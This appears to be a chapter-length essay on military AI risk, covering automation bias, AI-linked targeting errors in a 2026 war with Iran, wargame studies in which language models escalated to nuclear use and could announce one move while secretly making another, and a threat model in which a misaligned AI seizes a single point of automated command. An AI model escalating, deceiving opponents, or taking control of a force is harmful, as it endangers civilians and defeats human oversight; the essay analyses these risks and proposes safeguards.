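With error rates like these, a good machine may add little. Suppose 100 faults occur and the computer reports 90. People working alone would catch 97, while people with the computer would catch the 90 it reports and 59 per cent of the other ten, for a total of about 96. All the faults missed with the computer would be ones that it cannot detect.

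Michael Horowitz, who had objected to an American dead hand, and Lauren Kahn later ran an experiment closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, and people who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Most participants were not soldiers. Trained officers might do better, though the pilots in the engine-fire study were professionals too.

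### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation, and attributes CNN's account to four anonymous sources.

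In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) cites CNN's sources, who called the report "entirely false" and said military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source believed the incident "almost started a war".

The AI's role is less certain. A campaigning newsletter, Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), gives the most detail. In its account, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. It combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. But Keating writes that CNN's reporting does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI, or how anyone found the mistake. The newsletter's headline also describes the United States as almost striking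 the ship, while the sources described a boarding. The Pentagon did not comment.

If the newsletter's details are right, the analyst showed automation bias, but the officers who acted on the report may not have. They trusted a document in the usual format from another part of their organisation, and perhaps did not know that a chatbot had helped write it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

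An earlier case suggests that a boarding need not have led to war. In 1993 American officials, without any AI involved, wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. However, the two governments had weeks to negotiate an inspection in 1993, and the United States was not fighting a war nearby.

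### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. It helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. One was the site of an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

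The best account of the causes comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier.
2. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
3. In 2019 American analysts noticed the change and recorded it, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.
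4. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.
5. Nobody corrected the entry, and the missiles hit the school.

The fourth step looks like an error of omission, because the staff took the lack of a warning from the machine as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Apparently, each side had assumed that the other was checking the data.

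It remains unclear how much the AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Erfan's headline blames AI, while his article also lists outdated intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts, including cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians. Jack Shanahan, another retired general, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also thought that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of fighting terrorists.

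Old data had caused a similar disaster without modern AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and military databases still listed the embassy at its former address. Maven may have mattered mainly because it let officers handle more targets. If 1 per cent of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, ten strikes will hit the wrong place unless officers catch the errors, and they have less time to check each entry than they would with a list of 50.

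Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating reports that Palantir also upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. These changes could catch many outdated entries. But software can compare only the records it can access, so a second review would have missed the 2019 note unless someone had connected the two systems. Staff who know that a machine checks the data twice may also check less themselves. By late September, the US government had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

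Keating compares Minab with the early months of the war in Gaza. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas, even though it was wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts compare information. If the magazine is right, Lavender is a stronger case of automation bias than Minab, because the soldiers knew of the errors and still approved names after a brief look.

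### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Chatbots are built on *large language models*, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, partly to support decisions. Researchers have therefore begun to test what such models recommend in a crisis.

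In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models that are now long out of date run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Over 21 games and 329 turns, they played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose its actual action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides' choices took effect at the same time.

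At least one side used *tactical* nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. The table shows how often each model reached each of three escalation levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
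| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but when games would end on a set turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne concluded that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. This matters for nuclear command because a missile warning also sets a deadline.

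The design of the games probably explains part of these results. The side that escalated further on a given turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so restraint tended to lose. The prompts also described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

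Payne also gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more drastic, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its choice, which was a final warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear attack in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, takes its title from this two-to-one ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. The ratio is weak evidence about real accidents because Payne set their frequency himself. Both cases do show that a model leaves little room for error when it chooses an action just short of the worst.

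Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts models learn from. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote at length about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how human leaders would behave.

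In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the rules of the games lead AI models to escalate. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The models avoided war, even when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was also told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot separate the effect of the explicit goal from the effect of letting the models choose moves freely. Still, the result fits Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

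The largest test supports the view that design matters. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

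GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and this test, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is still well below the 64 per cent that Payne recorded for GPT-5.2, and his games with deadlines lasted only 11 turns on average. The opponent, the deadline and the reward for escalating probably explain much of the gap.

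For an officer seeking advice, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a very different one. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though the gap may partly reflect real differences in policy.

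Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether people would have been more consistent or more cautious. Their test was also multiple choice, with no opponent who could respond.

### When automated systems answer each other

When a model only gives advice, a person still has to act on it. If software on both sides acted by itself, the two systems could become far more tightly coupled, in Bracken's sense, than Cold War forces were.

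The danger depends on how many moves fit into the time people need to step in. Suppose each reply is 1.5 times as large as the move before it, and officers need a minute to notice an exchange and stop it. If people take 30 seconds to approve each reply, two replies fit into that minute, the second 2.25 times as large as the opening move. If software replies every second, the eighteenth reply will be more than 1,000 times as large as the opening move, and both sides will probably run out of weapons before the minute is up. Missiles and drones take time to reach their targets, which slows the exchange. Cyberattacks and radio jamming can take effect almost at once, so they are more likely to escalate before officers can stop them.

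In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a harmless example on Amazon, where two booksellers were using software to set the price of a book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and one reached 23.7 million dollars before anyone intervened. A price starting at 100 dollars would take 52 rounds to get that high. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so this would take about seven weeks, but at one round per second it would take less than a minute.

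Financial markets have come closer to that speed. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, high-speed trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The exchange's software then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Paul Scharre used this crash in his 2018 book *Army of None* to explain how a "flash war" might start. He pointed out that two armies at war have no referee who can stop them, as a market does.

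There is much less evidence from armed forces. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. That was a single game with invented technology. Payne's simulations cannot test the effect of speed because they proceed in turns rather than in real time.

Real accidents have mostly involved one automated system and its crew. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had seconds to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The Tornado could not fire back automatically, so the mistake did not lead to an exchange of fire. No publicly known battle has escalated because two automated systems kept responding to each other, but few armed forces have yet allowed such systems to do so.

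### A force in which nobody can refuse

In 1967 a hostile computer would have needed to deceive thousands of people to use a country's weapons. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that automation could remove this obstacle:

1. A commander controls a large force because each level turns a broad order into narrower ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes a course for a ship and a target for a gun crew.
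2. Soldiers usually obey, but they can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A corrupt order from above may therefore stop partway down.
3. Machines that obey perfectly would pass on every order, including a corrupt one.
4. As machines replace more levels of command, fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force. In the extreme case there is only one.
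5. Whoever or whatever takes over that point then controls the whole force.

Torges sees the beginnings of this in the US Air Force's plans for one piloted aircraft to direct several drones. The drones replace human pilots who might have hesitated. When a lead drone directs a swarm, machines give the orders as well as carry them out.

Three kinds of attacker could exploit such a force. A foreign enemy might hack it, a government insider might use it to stage a coup, or the AI itself might be *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Only the third resembles AM, and no known army has a network that would let a single AI system control most of its weapons. The first two dangers do not require an AI with aims of its own, and people have attempted coups for centuries.

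Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, borrowed from nuclear command:

- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Governments can use codes to authenticate them and protect the systems that carry them. American bomber crews authenticated their orders for the same reason.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids weaknesses that all the systems share.
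- *Soundness of command* is a check on the order itself. More than one party must agree to it, or the people and machines further down can refuse it on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

The value of containment depends on the systems being independent. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into any control system. If one system runs the whole force, the chance of losing everything is also 5 per cent. If five independently built systems each run a fifth, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 23 per cent, but the chance of losing all five falls to about one in 3 million. If the five use the same software and share its flaws, the chance of losing everything may be 5 per cent again.

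Checks on genuine orders matter most if a misaligned AI has already reached the top of the network, because its orders would carry the right codes and pass authentication. Containment would limit how much the AI could use, and a second person or an independent system could still block an order.

Torges expects commanders to accept the first two safeguards, which protect their control, and to resist checks on their orders, because those constrain them. A government may also not want extra approvals if it thinks its rival has none. Armed forces are already reorganising around the technology. Keating reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026 to oversee drones and AI.

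Nuclear command is also an imperfect model. Crews have to act together to launch an American missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The Air Force kept the Minuteman code at eight zeros for years, which suggests armed forces may defeat a safeguard they find inconvenient.

Another objection is that Torges may rely too much on human refusal. If one crew in ten refused an unlawful order, a force of 1,000 crews would still have about 900 willing to carry it out. Software might do better, since every copy could apply the same legal test without fear of punishment. But if the test were wrong, every copy would make the same mistake, and an enemy who learned how it worked could trick the whole force into refusing lawful orders.

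Some officers would also object to a weapon that judges its commander's orders, since it might seem a step towards AM. The narrow grounds for refusal that Torges suggests partly address this concern. A drone that can refuse an order is fail-safe if it cannot choose a different target or give orders to other drones.
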